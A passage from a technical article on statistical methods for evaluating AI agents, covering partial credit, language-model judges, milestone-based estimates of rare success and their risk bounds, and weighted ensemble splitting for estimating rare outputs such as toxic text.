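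This order suggests that step counts rose before full completions did. The evidence is weak because it comes from only five models and one task, but a tester who recorded only full completions would have seen much less of the change between those models.

### How much noise do more checks remove?

If ten checks were independent, the variance of their average would be a tenth of the variance of one check. But checks on the same run share its luck, because one early mistake can spoil many of them. For K checks that each have variance σ², with a correlation of ρ between every pair, the variance of the average is

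σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/K].

With ten checks and a correlation of 0.5, the variance of their average is 0.55σ², only 45% lower than a single check's, and the typical error falls by about a quarter. A hundred checks would give 0.505σ², and adding more could never bring it below 0.5σ². With the ten checks, comparing success rates of 20% and 25% would take about 600 runs per agent instead of 1,090, if each check varied as much as the outcome does and the agents still differed by five points.

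In some tasks the correlation is close to 1. In two of the research tasks from Wang and colleagues, the average share of tests passed equaled the share of runs that passed every test, at 45% and 60%. This can only happen if each run passed all of the tests or none of them, so partial credit added no information. Prerequisites raise the correlation, because a run that fails the first milestone also fails the rest.

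Partial credit can also shrink the gap between agents. Version 2.0 of Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench tested 15 models and added 30 tasks in which the agent sees the output of a hidden program and has to write one that behaves the same way. Li and colleagues score these tasks on a six-stage ladder. The average score was 0.221 with a pass-or-fail check and 0.653 on the ladder, so the ladder gives a lot of credit for unfinished work. That helps to separate weak agents more than strong ones. GPT-6 Astra reached 0.95 on 24 of the 30 tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol on 18, a gap of 20 percentage points. Their average ladder scores were 0.93 and 0.84, a gap of 9 points. The ladder therefore makes these two models easier to compare only if it cuts the noise by a factor of more than 2.2. Li and colleagues scored only one run per model and task, so we can't tell from their results whether it does.

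### When progress and success disagree

Consider two agents on a task with ten equally weighted subtasks. A steady agent passes nine of them in every run and always fails the tenth. It scores 0.90 on average and never succeeds. An erratic agent passes all ten in 40% of its runs and only two in the others. Its average score is

0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.52.

Under partial credit, the steady agent ranks first, 0.38 ahead of the erratic agent. The erratic agent's score has a standard deviation of 0.39 between runs, so the standard error of its mean after 25 runs is 0.08. The gap between the agents is almost five times that standard error.

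Giving the last subtask extra weight doesn't necessarily change which agent scores higher. Suppose the tenth subtask carries half of the total weight and the erratic agent misses it whenever it fails the task. The steady agent still leads, 0.50 to 0.47, and the order reverses only when the tenth subtask carries more than 54% of the weight. The success threshold matters even more here, since lowering it from 0.95 to 0.90 raises the steady agent's success rate from 0% to 100%.

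Which ranking is right depends on the purpose. The steady agent is better for someone who can easily do the tenth subtask by hand, while the erratic one, which has a 78% chance of at least one success in three attempts, is better for someone who can recognise a correct result and run the agent again. Only the success rate measures how often an agent finishes the task alone.

Real disagreements between the two rankings tend to be smaller. In the Minecraft tasks with more than one milestone, Ju and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 completed 43.4% of the milestones and GPT-5.2 completed 40.9%. Yet GPT-5.2 finished more tasks, 9.8% against 7.6% (54 against 42 out of 553), a difference that luck could produce. On the Mac tasks with several applications, GPT-5.4 completed 45.0% of tasks in a harness called OpenClaw and 41.4% in one called AgentS3, a difference of only five tasks out of 140, but its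 checkpoint score was three points lower in OpenClaw. These cases show that a tester can reach opposite conclusions from the same runs, though they don't show that the two rankings truly differ.

The steady agent fails because of one hard step, and real tasks can have such steps too. In one of the research tasks, an agent has to review a paper with fabricated data, where every reported result ends in the same decimal digits. Wang and colleagues found that only one combination of model and harness noticed the digits, while most agents listed lesser flaws. Those other reviews may look mostly complete, but they miss the fabrication, which was the point of the task.

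This makes near-misses hard to interpret. Li and colleagues expect them to be an early sign of progress, which is plausible if the remaining checks resemble the ones the agent already passes. But if the last check needs a skill the agent lacks, the score could stay at 0.9 for a long time. A missing last step also can't explain every unsolved task. Version 2.0 has 24 tasks that no model solved, and on nine of them no model scored above 0.2.

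### Credit for doing nothing, and for work later undone

Some checkpoints give an agent credit even if it does nothing. Two InternVL models could not write commands in the format that OpenClaw requires, and they stopped after a single step. They completed no tasks, but Fu and colleagues report a checkpoint score of 4.9% for both, because some checkpoints test whether existing files are unchanged. If the two UI-TARS models also got those points, the larger one scored 8.0 points above this floor and the smaller one 4.0. In that case, the larger model made twice as much progress, although its raw score was only about 1.4 times as high. A tester can easily find the floor by scoring an agent that does nothing.

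An agent can also make progress and then undo it. For version 2.0, Li and colleagues ran the checks every 30 minutes. They found 65 runs that ended more than 0.05 below their score at 30 or 60 minutes. Most of these runs were on games and puzzles, where a bad move can ruin a good position. Gains were much more common, and 267 of 693 runs improved by more than 0.05 after the first half-hour.

*Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (Gan, He and colleagues, 2026) tracks progress after every action on 165 website tasks. The score P(t) is the share of subgoals that the record confirms after step t. The change P(t) − P(t − 1) is negative if the agent leaves a correct page or overwrites a correct entry.

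A designer has to choose between crediting the final state and crediting the best state reached. The user only gets the final state, so crediting the best state can overstate how well an agent did. McFadyen and colleagues normally credit a run with its best submission. When they used the first or last submission instead, success rates fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, where models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

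### Errors by the judge

Programs can check most of the milestones described so far, but people have to write the checks. Gandhi and colleagues needed about 150 hours of human work for 120 tasks. They also use a language model to judge what a program can't, such as whether a new slide title has the right meaning. Some disagreements they found between the scores and human expectations came from the model misreading an image.

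Qin, Yin and Wang (2026), in *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories*, automate more of the work. One language model writes a checklist from the task's instructions and official tests before seeing any runs. Another model reads the log of a run and marks each item "yes", "no" or, if the log has too little evidence, "abstain". The score is the number of "yes" marks divided by the total number of "yes" and "no" marks. An optional last step adds the official result as one more item, so a run that satisfies all nine graded items but fails the official tests scores 9/10 instead of 9/9.

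To test the judge, Qin and colleagues took 218 items that it had marked "yes" and replaced the decisive evidence in the log with a plausible but wrong value. The judge changed 73.5% of the marks to "no" and 4.6% to "abstain". It left about 22% at "yes", and in those cases it had either missed the change or never relied on that evidence. The scores also depended on which model did the judging. Two judges' rankings of the runs had a correlation of only 0.615.

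How well the checklist separates success from failure depends on what the log contains. On Terminal-Bench, Qin and colleagues compared one successful and one failed run of each task. The successful run scored higher in 40 of 69 usable pairs and lower in 2, with 27 ties. Counting each tie as half gives a within-task AUROC of 0.78, although the two runs in a pair may come from different agents. On SWE-bench Verified, 58 of 74 pairs were ties, so the AUROC could be at most 0.61 even if every other pair was ordered correctly. The judge abstained on 42% of the items there. Both runs in a pair often seemed to satisfy the issue description, and only the official tests distinguished them.

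Even with a perfect judge, the score from a single run depends partly on luck. Qin and colleagues also compared runs of the same agent on the same task with and without a "skill", which is a set of written instructions for that kind of work. Among 879 pairs where both runs failed, the score was more than 0.10 higher with the skill in 20.9% and more than 0.10 lower in 18.7%. They interpret these differences as effects of the skills that pass or fail scoring had hidden. But chance alone would also produce rises and falls in nearly equal numbers, and each pair has only one run with the skill and one without.

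The official result can also be wrong. Gan and colleagues reviewed every failed run of GPT-5.5 on their website tasks in four set-ups. Counting the successes that the automatic checker had missed, often because the answer had the wrong format, raised the success rates by 5.5 to 8.5 percentage points. In one set-up, raising the limit from 15 to 25 actions had appeared to lower the success rate from 29.7% to 26.1%, but the corrected rates were 35.2% and 34.5%. Gan and colleagues did not review the passes, so they could not find runs that the checker had wrongly passed. When a run is scored on several checks, one faulty check affects only part of its credit.

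### Do people agree with the scores?

Gandhi and colleagues had people make two to four attempts at each of 30 PowerPoint tasks, with deliberately different levels of progress. They then compared each attempt's score with its intended level. The rank correlation was 0.84, but agreement varied a lot between levels.

| Intended level | Intended score | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| No progress | 0 | 100% |
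| Some progress | above 0, below 0.5 | 44% |
| Significant progress | 0.5 or more, below 1 | 62% |
| Perfect | 1 | 89% |

The scores were least reliable in the middle of the range, where partial credit is supposed to tell us more than pass or fail. The correlation is high partly because the attempts ranged from nothing to perfect. Runs by similar agents would differ less and be harder to rank.

Ju and colleagues had people review Minecraft tasks that language models had generated. Reviewers accepted a task only if its prerequisite graph was valid, the scene was good enough and every milestone rule tested the right thing. They rejected 11% of the tasks with one milestone and 34% of those with four. Each additional milestone adds a rule that can be wrong, so automatically generated tasks need the most checking when they are long, which is also when partial credit is most useful.

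Qin and colleagues tested the checklist on 96 real runs from 12 tasks. When people judged which of two runs on the same task had gone better, the checklist agreed with them 73% of the time, compared with 61% when the same model gave each run a single overall score. The rank correlation between the checklist and people's ratings of progress was only 0.38, partly because people did not agree closely with each other. Their agreement was 0.47 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

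The reviewers saw the logs but not the official results. On average, they gave successful runs 8.9 out of 10 for progress and failed runs 7.9. Most failures looked nearly finished to them, so a score that matched their ratings exactly would still be a poor guide to which runs had succeeded.

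## Can success rates on separate stages be multiplied into a chance of finishing?

A partial-credit score measures how far an agent gets, but not how often it finishes. *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (Phuong, Aitchison and colleagues, 2024) proposed the milestone method for tasks that agents almost never finish. The tester uses milestones to divide the task into stages, starts the agent at the beginning of each stage, measures how often it completes that stage, and multiplies the rates to estimate its chance of finishing the whole task.

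### How the milestone method works

Suppose a task has k milestones, M₁ to Mₖ, and the agent must reach them in that order. Its success rate is then

P = P(M₁) × P(M₂ | M₁) × … × P(Mₖ | M₁, …, Mₖ₋₁),

where each factor after the first is the probability of reaching a milestone once the run has reached all the earlier ones. These factors are called conditional success rates. The formula is exact even if the stages depend on each other.

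To measure the success rate on a later stage, the tester needs to start the agent from a state where the earlier stages are already complete. If the task is to fix a program and then use its output in a calculation, for example, the tester can give the agent a working program and test only the calculation. Phuong and colleagues used human-written solutions to the earlier stages. In *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024) instead continued from the agent's own successful attempts at the previous stage.

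Suppose an agent completes each stage of a five-stage task with probability 0.3 once it has completed the earlier ones. Its chance of finishing the task is 0.3⁵ = 0.00243, or about one run in 410. The table compares the expected number of attempts at each stage in 100 full runs with the number when 100 stage attempts are divided equally among the five stages.

| Stage | 100 full runs | Milestone method |
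|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20 |
| 2 | 30 | 20 |
| 3 | 9 | 20 |
| 4 | 2.7 | 20 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 20 |

In full runs, most attempts are at the first stage, so the tester learns almost nothing about the last. There is a 78% chance that none of the 100 runs succeeds and the tester reports a success rate of zero. If the tester instead makes 20 attempts at each stage and multiplies the success rates, the chance of a zero estimate is 0.4%.

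The relative standard deviation, which is an estimate's standard deviation divided by the true value, measures the gain. For n attempts at each of k stages with success rate p, and for N full runs with success rate P, it is

√([1 + (1 − p)/(np)]ᵏ − 1) = √(1.117⁵ − 1) ≈ 0.86 for the product, and

√((1 − P)/(NP)) = √(0.998/0.243) ≈ 2.0 for full runs.

Matching the product's precision would take about 560 full runs. An error of 0.86 is still large enough that estimates of half or double the true rate would be common.

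Stage attempts are also shorter than full runs. If every attempt uses all its allotted time and each stage gets a fifth of the total, 100 stage attempts take as long as 20 full runs, and the chance of finishing estimated from 20 full runs has a relative standard deviation of 4.5. The advantage of stage attempts is smaller if the tester can stop a full run as soon as it fails a stage. An average full run then covers only 1.4 stages, so 70 full runs fit in the same time, and the relative standard deviation falls to 2.4. Neither comparison includes the time needed to prepare the starting states.

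Højmark and colleagues prove that the product never has a higher variance than the estimate from full runs, but their proof compares N attempts at every stage with N full runs. In the example, that would be 500 stage attempts against 100 full runs. They also use an approximate formula for the variance of a product, which gives 0.76 in the example, while the exact figure is 0.86.

With equal numbers of attempts, the milestone method can be noisier than full runs. Suppose a task has two stages, and the agent completes each 90% of the time. Fifty attempts per stage give a standard error of 5.4 percentage points, compared with 3.9 for 100 full runs. Since each stage attempt takes half as long as a full run, the fair comparison is with 50 full runs, whose standard error is 5.5 points. The method reduces the standard error a lot on tasks the agent rarely completes, but very little on easy ones.

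### Which stage rates can be multiplied?

A tester can also calculate conditional success rates from full runs. *I2O2I-Nav* (2026), a benchmark in which agents navigate from inside one building to the inside of another, does this by counting. If Nₖ of N runs complete the first k stages, the rate for stage k is Nₖ/Nₖ₋₁. Multiplying the rates for all K stages gives

(N₁/N) × (N₂/N₁) × … × (N_K/N_K₋₁) = N_K/N,

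which is just the share of runs that succeeded. Multiplication by itself therefore adds no precision. The milestone method gains precision from its extra attempts at late stages, and it is unbiased only if those attempts succeed as often as they would in a full run. If no run reaches a stage, the rate for that stage is undefined, not zero, and full runs provide no information about it.

A common mistake is to multiply each stage's overall success rate instead of its conditional rate. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, give the formula for two steps with success rates p₁ and p₂ and a correlation of ρ between their results. The probability that both succeed is

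p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

In their example, a single coin toss decides both steps, and each succeeds half the time, so the product of the rates is 1/4. The true probability that both succeed is 1/2 if both need heads, and 0 if one needs heads and the other tails. Weaker correlations also matter. Two steps that each succeed 30% of the time, with a correlation of 0.5, both succeed 19.5% of the time, more than twice the product of 9%.

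In real runs, success at different stages is probably positively correlated in most cases, because a run that has gone well so far tends to have useful information and few hidden mistakes. Lin and colleagues measured this in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. For both models they tested, the product of the separate step success rates was lower than the actual rate of finishing at every length beyond a few steps.

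It is also risky to assume that later stages are as hard as the first. In *FeatureArc* (2026), coding agents build a feature and then extend their own code over several requests. They passed the first stage in 62.7% of runs. If every stage had that success rate, agents would complete 39% of two-stage tasks and 10% of five-stage tasks. They completed 44.4% of two-stage tasks but only 1.5% of tasks with five or more stages, so the first-stage rate was a poor guide to later stages. The low completion rate on longer tasks isn't necessarily due to agents building on their own code, because some of those tasks have more than five stages and longer tasks may have harder ones.

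### How well did the estimates match full runs?

Højmark and colleagues tested the milestone method with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o on ten computer tasks, each with two to eight milestones. They made 100 full runs of each task and 100 attempts at each milestone. They graded each full run in two ways: strict grading required the agent to submit every milestone correctly and in order, while outcome grading counted only the final answer.

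| Task | Milestone estimate | Upper limit | Full runs, strict | Full runs, outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent script | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1% | 3% |
| Marathon pace | 17.6% | 23.2% | 20% | 25% |
| Fibonacci square | 24.8% | 32.8% | 27% | 29% |
| Secret Santa | 31.7% | 39.8% | 38% | 48% |
| Debugging program | 36.4% | 45.2% | 30% | 40% |
| Scavenger hunt | 39.2% | 47.7% | 46% | 79% |
| Freon volume | 55.6% | 64.9% | 58% | 91% |
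| Collatz sequence | 66.6% | 75.3% | 72% | 76% |
| Food sales | 76.9% | 84.4% | 73% | 95% |
| Double then double | 95.2% | 96.6% | 96% | 96% |

Under strict grading, the measured success rate fell outside the estimate's interval on only one task, the agent script. That may have been luck, since a true rate of 0.3% would give a 26% chance of at least one success in 100 runs. The agreement is good, but the other nine tasks all had success rates of at least 20%, so full runs would have been enough to measure them. The test therefore provides little evidence about how well the method works for rare successes, which are the reason for using it.

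Under outcome grading, seven of the ten success rates were above the upper limit. The rates for marathon pace and Collatz sequence were within two percentage points of the limit, well within the noise expected from 100 runs. The gaps for scavenger hunt, freon volume, food sales and the agent script are far too large to be due to chance. For the agent script, three successes in 100 runs would be very unlikely at a true rate of 0.3%.

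Agents can often reach the goal without following the tester's milestones. In the scavenger hunt, the agent gave the right final answer in 79 runs but also submitted every milestone correctly and in order in only 46 of them. The milestone method estimates how often the agent succeeds by the prescribed route, and the true success rate is

P(success) = P(success by the prescribed route) + P(success in any other way).

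More attempts per stage make the estimate more precise but don't correct for the missing term. Højmark and colleagues chose highly sequential tasks, which should have favoured the method. They expect a larger bias on realistic tasks, such as debugging a large codebase, where an agent could sensibly start with any of several bugs.

In a safety test, underestimating the success rate is worse than overestimating it, because it makes a dangerous agent look safer than it is. The models are old, but newer ones probably know more ways to solve a task, which would make the problem worse. The method works best on tasks where every route must pass through the same points. For example, an agent can't send a file before it has access to it. If the tester can't find such points, the product is at best a lower bound on the success rate.

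### Does a prepared state match one the agent would reach?

Even with the right milestones, a later stage may be easier or harder when the agent starts from a prepared state than it would be in a full run. If the prepared state comes from a person's solution, it may be cleaner than anything the agent would write, or it may use an approach that the agent can't continue.

In *Reach or Solve?*, Liu and Qian (2026) studied this question in ALFWorld with two versions of a model, one trained on demonstrations and one trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards). They let one version work until the task was two actions from success. They then made identical copies of that state and let each version take the last two actions.

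In unfamiliar rooms, the demonstration-trained version reached such a state in 13.3% of runs and finished from 43.8% of the states it had reached. Multiplying these gives 5.8%, which is its overall success rate in this set-up. When it started from states that the other version had reached, it finished from 58.6% of them. Using that figure for the last stage would have given an estimated overall success rate of 7.8%, a third too high.

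The 43.8% comes from only 16 states, so the difference could be luck. The difference was in the same direction in familiar rooms, with 31.6% of 19 states against 53.1% of 98. All the states were equally far from success, so distance can't explain the gap. If the gap is real, it could come from the record of earlier actions, which the agent can read, or from the kinds of task on which each version gets that far.

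What the agent receives along with the state may matter too. *Handoff Debt* (2026) interrupted coding agents and had a second agent take over. When the takeover came after the first test result, the second agent solved 48.0% of 75 tasks with only the code, and 56.0% with the full record of the first agent's work as well. When it came after the first edit following a failed test, the second agent solved 35.5% and 48.4% of 31 tasks, a difference of four tasks. Both gaps are small enough to be due to chance. But a tester who gives the agent a half-finished repository without the history it would normally have is testing a different situation.

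Højmark and colleagues avoided much of this by restoring the text of one of the agent's own successful attempts, together with the number of messages it had left. But if an early stage is hard and only a few attempts pass it, all 100 attempts at the next stage must start from those few. If they happen to be poor starting points, every later estimate is less accurate, and the variance is higher than the formula for independent attempts implies. Splitting methods, which the next section covers, also continue from reached states and can do so without bias.

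### Can an expert help the agent past a stage it always fails?

If an agent never completes one stage, the product is zero however well it does on the others. Phuong and colleagues proposed a second method for such cases, called expert best-of-N. At each step, the model generates N candidate messages. The tester sorts them by the probability the model gave them, and an expert chooses the first one that would make progress.

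If the chosen message is at position i, the estimated success rate is multiplied by

1/(i(i + 1)).

The factor is 1/2 for the first position, 1/6 for the second and 1/12 for the third. The factors add up to 1 over all positions, so Phuong and colleagues could treat them as a probability distribution over the expert's choices. In information theory, a choice with probability q conveys log₂(1/q) bits, so choosing the first message counts as one bit of help and choosing the second counts as about 2.6 bits.

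The factor depends only on position, not on how likely the agent was to make progress by itself. It should be close to 1 when almost every candidate would work, but it can never exceed 1/2. A task with ten easy steps therefore gets an estimate of at most 1/1,024, even if the agent nearly always completes it.

This happened in Højmark and colleagues' simplest task, where the agent submits the number 1, doubles it, submits the result and so on. The agent succeeded in 96% of runs, but the expert best-of-N estimate was 0.4%, which is what eight choices of the first message would produce. On freon volume, the estimate was 0.2%, against a strict success rate of 58%. The estimates were below the measured rates on all ten tasks. However, there were only three expert-guided runs per task. Højmark and colleagues also left out the guided runs that failed, which can only have raised the estimates.

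The factor can also be too high for a single step. If only the top-ranked of 16 messages works, the agent would probably choose it about one time in 16 without help, but the factor is still 1/2. No fixed conversion from bits to probability can correct this. Højmark and colleagues point out that a tester can add trivial steps, such as printing a greeting, to an easy task until it needs as many bits as a hard one. The two tasks would still have very different success rates.

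A correct version would use importance sampling, a standard way to estimate an average from samples from a different distribution. Each step's factor would be the probability that the agent takes the chosen action on its own, divided by the probability that this action is chosen with the expert's help. Both probabilities depend on what all the other candidates would have led to, which can't be determined from the position of the first useful message.

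### What can a tester conclude if every attempt fails?

Sometimes an agent fails every attempt at every stage. Without expert help, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra each failed all ten attempts at each of the four milestones in "Implement paper", a task from Phuong and colleagues. Multiplying the success rates gives zero, but a model's 40 failures don't prove that it can't succeed. Phuong and colleagues therefore reported an upper bound of less than one in 2,700 on the chance that one complete run succeeds.

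A deployed agent may get many attempts. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) calculate what an all-failure record implies about a whole series of attempts (a "campaign"), where each attempt is one try at one milestone. The answer depends heavily on how much progress is lost when an attempt fails.

Under full reset, every failure sends the agent back to the start, so it has to pass all k milestones in a row. This could be the case if defenders notice each failed step of an attack and shut the attacker out. With B attempts, there are about B places where a winning streak could begin, and each succeeds with probability pᵏ. The chance of finishing is therefore about

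Bpᵏ.

Under full retention, the agent keeps every milestone it has passed, as an attacker might if stolen passwords go on working. It then needs only k successes anywhere among the B attempts. There are about Bᵏ/k! ways to place them, so the chance of finishing is about

(Bp)ᵏ/k!.

Both approximations require p to be small. The one for full reset also requires Bpᵏ to be small, and the one for full retention requires Bp to be small. With k = 4 milestones, p = 0.001 and B = 100 attempts, the chance of finishing is about one in ten billion under full reset and about one in 240,000 under full retention.

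A tester can turn 40 failures into a limit on risk by first finding which success rates remain plausible. If the agent passes each milestone with probability p, all 40 attempts fail with probability (1 − p)⁴⁰. This drops to 2.5% at p = 0.088, so the tester can rule out higher rates with 97.5% confidence. At p = 0.088, the agent passes four milestones in a row with probability 0.088⁴, or about 0.00006.

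Suppose the tester wants the chance of finishing to be at most 1%. Under full reset, a streak of four can begin at B − 3 places, so the limit is

(B − 3) × 0.00006 ≤ 0.01,

which allows up to 169 attempts. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues raise this to 185 with a computer-assisted proof that calculates the risk more exactly. Under full retention, the agent needs at least four successes in B attempts. At p = 0.088 the chance of that is 0.8% with ten attempts and 1.2% with eleven, so the same record allows only ten. These limits also hold if the success rates differ between milestones.

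The next table gives the number of attempts allowed at the same risk and confidence for other records in which every attempt failed, using the simpler bound for full reset.

| Milestones | Failures at each | Attempts allowed, full reset | Attempts allowed, full retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| 4 | 5 | 15 | 6 |
| 4 | 10 | 169 | 10 |
| 4 | 20 | 2,427 | 19 |
| 4 | 40 | 37,061 | 37 |
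| 6 | 10 | 222,455 | 31 |

With four milestones, doubling the number of tests roughly halves the highest plausible p, which cuts p⁴ by a factor of about 16. This greatly increases the number of allowed attempts under full reset but only about doubles it under full retention. Certifying a risk of one in 10,000 over a million attempts would take about 1,200 failed tests under full reset and 16 million under full retention. Testing from milestones therefore can't realistically rule out success in a long campaign if the agent keeps its progress.

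Many real tasks lie in between, with checkpoints that save progress at some milestones but not at others. If an agent has a 0.1 chance of passing each milestone, it needs about ten attempts to complete a segment with one milestone and about a thousand for a segment with three. Given 100 attempts, it will almost certainly complete the short segment, so the risk depends mainly on the long one. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues prove that, when successes are rare, the most efficient test uses nearly all its attempts on the segments that the agent would still rarely complete, and divides those attempts equally among the milestones in those segments.

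### When do failed tests fail to limit the risk?

The calculation depends on three conditions:

- The agent must pass every milestone in order, with no other route to the goal, and failures must erase at least as much progress as the reset rule assumes.
- Every attempt must count towards B.
- Whatever has happened before, the next attempt at a milestone must succeed with at most the probability that applied to the prepared state in the test.

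The condition on order fails when an agent can reach the goal by another route, and the outcome-graded runs show how common such routes can be. The cap on later success rates is an even stricter condition, because it must hold after every possible history, not just on average. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call it the transport assumption and stress that the test does not check it.

Multiplying success rates can give the wrong chance of finishing, even with only two milestones and full retention. Suppose a hidden factor is favourable in a share r of campaigns. Every attempt succeeds if it is favourable and fails otherwise. A tester who starts each test as a fresh campaign measures a success rate of r at both milestones and multiplies these to get r² as the probability of completing the task in two attempts. The true probability is r. If r is 1%, the calculated probability is one in 10,000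 and the true probability is one in 100.

Such a factor could be an early choice of tool that makes every later step in the campaign work. With four milestones and r = 5%, all 40 fresh tests would fail 13% of the time. The tester would then certify a risk of at most 1%, although the agent has a 5% chance of finishing in its first four attempts. The certificate should be wrong at most 2.5% of the time, so the hidden factor makes it far less reliable than intended.

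The same issue arises when a tester wants to guarantee that a system is reliable. According to *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026), the product of stage success rates is a valid lower bound if each rate holds from every correct starting state. Five stages that each succeed at least 95% of the time would then finish the whole task at least 77% of the time. A success rate averaged over separately chosen starting states is not enough, because the earlier stages may produce harder states.

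Learning between attempts can also break the cap. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, built 56 small interactive worlds with hidden rules. A model reached the goal in 0.6% of attempts when it knew nothing about the rules, and in 95.8% when it was given a statement of them in at most 300 characters. Testing the model only from fresh starts would have recorded almost all failures, and would have given very little information about an agent that had worked out the rules.

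Liu's agents learned from experience when they could see the full history of their earlier attempts. They learned more slowly when each attempt began with only a short note from the previous one. After eight attempts, agents with notes had got about as far as agents with the full history had after four. A tester can allow for this learning by giving the agent the notes and memory it would have late in a campaign. But hidden factors shared by all the attempts in one campaign would remain, and a tester can detect those directly only by running several whole campaigns.

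## How can promising runs be copied without biasing the estimate?

The milestone method starts late stages from prepared states, which may be easier than the ones an agent would reach, and it misses attempts that succeed by other routes. Splitting can avoid both problems. The tester starts many attempts at the whole task, pauses them at a checkpoint, copies those that look promising and drops some of the others. Each attempt has a weight, its share of the total probability, and the tester adjusts the weights so they still add up to 1.

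Huber and Kim introduced weighted ensemble sampling, a form of splitting, in 1996 to simulate how molecules bind. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) uses it to estimate how often a language model writes harmful text.

### One round with eight attempts

Suppose a tester starts eight attempts at a task, each with weight 1/8. The method repeats three steps:

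1. **Propagate.** The agent continues every attempt to the next checkpoint, and the weights stay the same.
2. **Group.** The tester sorts the attempts into bins by an intermediate signal, such as the number of tests passed so far. Here two attempts land in a promising bin, with a total weight of 2/8, and six land elsewhere, with 6/8.
3. **Resample.** The tester decides how many attempts each bin gets next. Liu and colleagues give every occupied bin about the same number, so each bin here gets four. The tester fills each place by drawing at random from the attempts already in that bin, with chances proportional to their weights. One attempt may fill several places and another none. The new attempts share their bin's weight equally, so each promising one has weight 1/16 and each of the others 3/16.

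The estimated success rate is the total weight of the attempts that succeeded. If the only success is a promising copy, the estimate is its weight, 1/16. Counting it as one success in eight would ignore the extra attempts the tester gave to the promising bin.

### Why the average stays right

The argument uses the value function, V, which is an attempt's chance of success from its current state. The tester doesn't need to know V. At the start, the sum of each attempt's weight times its V equals the agent's success rate, because every attempt's V is that rate and the weights add up to 1. At the end, the sum equals the estimate, because V is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. So the estimate is unbiased if no step changes the sum on average.

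Neither propagation nor resampling biases the estimate. Propagation doesn't because V before a step is the average of V after it. For resampling, suppose the two promising attempts have V = 0.3 and V = 0.1, and each has weight 1/8. Before resampling they contribute (0.3 + 0.1)/8 = 0.05. Each of the four new attempts has weight 1/16 and is equally likely to copy either one, so its average V is 0.2, and together they contribute 4 × 0.2/16 = 0.05 on average. Resampling does add variance, because the actual draw might copy the better attempt four times and give 0.075, or the worse one four times and give 0.025.

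The tester can base the grouping rule and the number of places per bin on anything observed up to the checkpoint, and can change both from one checkpoint to the next. This argument still holds as long as every occupied bin keeps at least one place. *Analysis and optimization of weighted ensemble sampling* (Aristoff, 2016) also proves that the method is unbiased when the bins adapt along the way.

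The argument also holds when an agent's next action depends on everything it has done so far. In *The "weighted ensemble" path sampling method is statistically exact*, Zhang, Jasnow and Zuckerman (2008) tested a random walk that prefers places it has visited least, so each step depends on the whole path. The estimated chance of reaching the far wall first was 10.865% with the weighted ensemble and 10.854% with ordinary simulation, a difference within the noise.

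### How much does a poor signal cost?

Suppose a quarter of an agent's runs reach a promising state halfway through, and 4% of those go on to succeed. No other run succeeds, so the success rate is 1%. With N plain attempts, the variance of the estimate is 0.0099/N. If the tester recognises the promising state and gives it half of the places, the variance is

[0.0003 + 0.25² × 0.0384/0.5]/N = 0.0051/N.

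The 0.0003 comes from luck in the first half, and 0.0384 is the variance of one outcome from the promising state. The tester would need about 1.9 times as many plain attempts for the same precision.

Now suppose the signal is random, so a random quarter of the runs gets half of the places. The variance rises to 0.0127/N, 28% higher than with plain attempts. The estimate still averages 1%, but the tester has wasted effort on copies of runs that were no better than the rest.

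Dropping nearly all of the unpromising runs is also a mistake if a few of them can succeed. Liu and colleagues show that the best number of places for a bin is proportional to the bin's weight times the standard deviation of V at the next checkpoint among runs in that bin. If the unpromising runs in the example succeed 0.1% of the time, they should still get about a third of the places, because they carry three-quarters of the weight.

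The signal is only used to sort runs into bins, so it doesn't have to be calibrated. A value model that halves every probability could still separate good prefixes from bad ones.

### Measured gains in text generation

Liu and colleagues first tested the method on a small model that continues children's stories. The target was text that a classifier scored above a high threshold for toxicity. Each ensemble had 14,336 attempts of 20 tokens, with a checkpoint every four tokens. They repeated every setting 40 times and also drew 1,048,576 plain samples for reference.

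The comparison covers several signals, including a hybrid of the model's internal activations and the toxicity score. The score gives little information about the first few words, so the hybrid starts with the activations, grouped by similarity into 12 clusters, and switches to the score later. The table gives results for two stories. The gain is the number of plain samples needed to match the ensemble's precision, divided by the number of attempts in the ensemble.

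| Signal | Story 1, estimate per 100,000 | Story 1, gain | Story 2, estimate per 100,000 | Story 2, gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reference | 2.19 | – | 1.24 | – |
| Hybrid (last layer, switch at token 8) | 1.97 | 2.5 | 1.29 | 2.2 |
| Toxicity score only | 0.27 | 23.6 | 1.86 | 0.4 |
| Random bins | 1.79 | 0.2 | 2.14 | 0.2 |

The gain of 23.6 is misleading because the average estimate behind it is 88% too low. The method is unbiased, so probably a few ensembles would give very large estimates, but none of the 40 did. The spread between the 40 would then look small because they all missed the same rare paths. A tester who relied on that spread would be too confident in an estimate that is far too low.

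This problem makes the other gains less certain. For the first story, Liu and colleagues tried 32 combinations of internal signal and switching point, and the average estimates ranged from 94% too low to 209% too high. The three combinations they selected for comparison were all within 25% of the reference and had gains of 2.0, 2.5 and 6.9. Someone who had to choose a signal without a reference should expect smaller gains. The reference is also noisy, because it is based on about 23 toxic continuations for the first story and 13 for the second.

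Splitting found the rare event far more reliably than plain sampling. With 14,336 plain samples, a tester would see no toxic continuation of the first story about 73% of the time, but only 18% of the hybrid ensembles produced none. About 40% of the final texts in the hybrid ensembles were toxic, but the gain was only 2.5 because many of those texts continued the same few prefixes and so were not independent observations.

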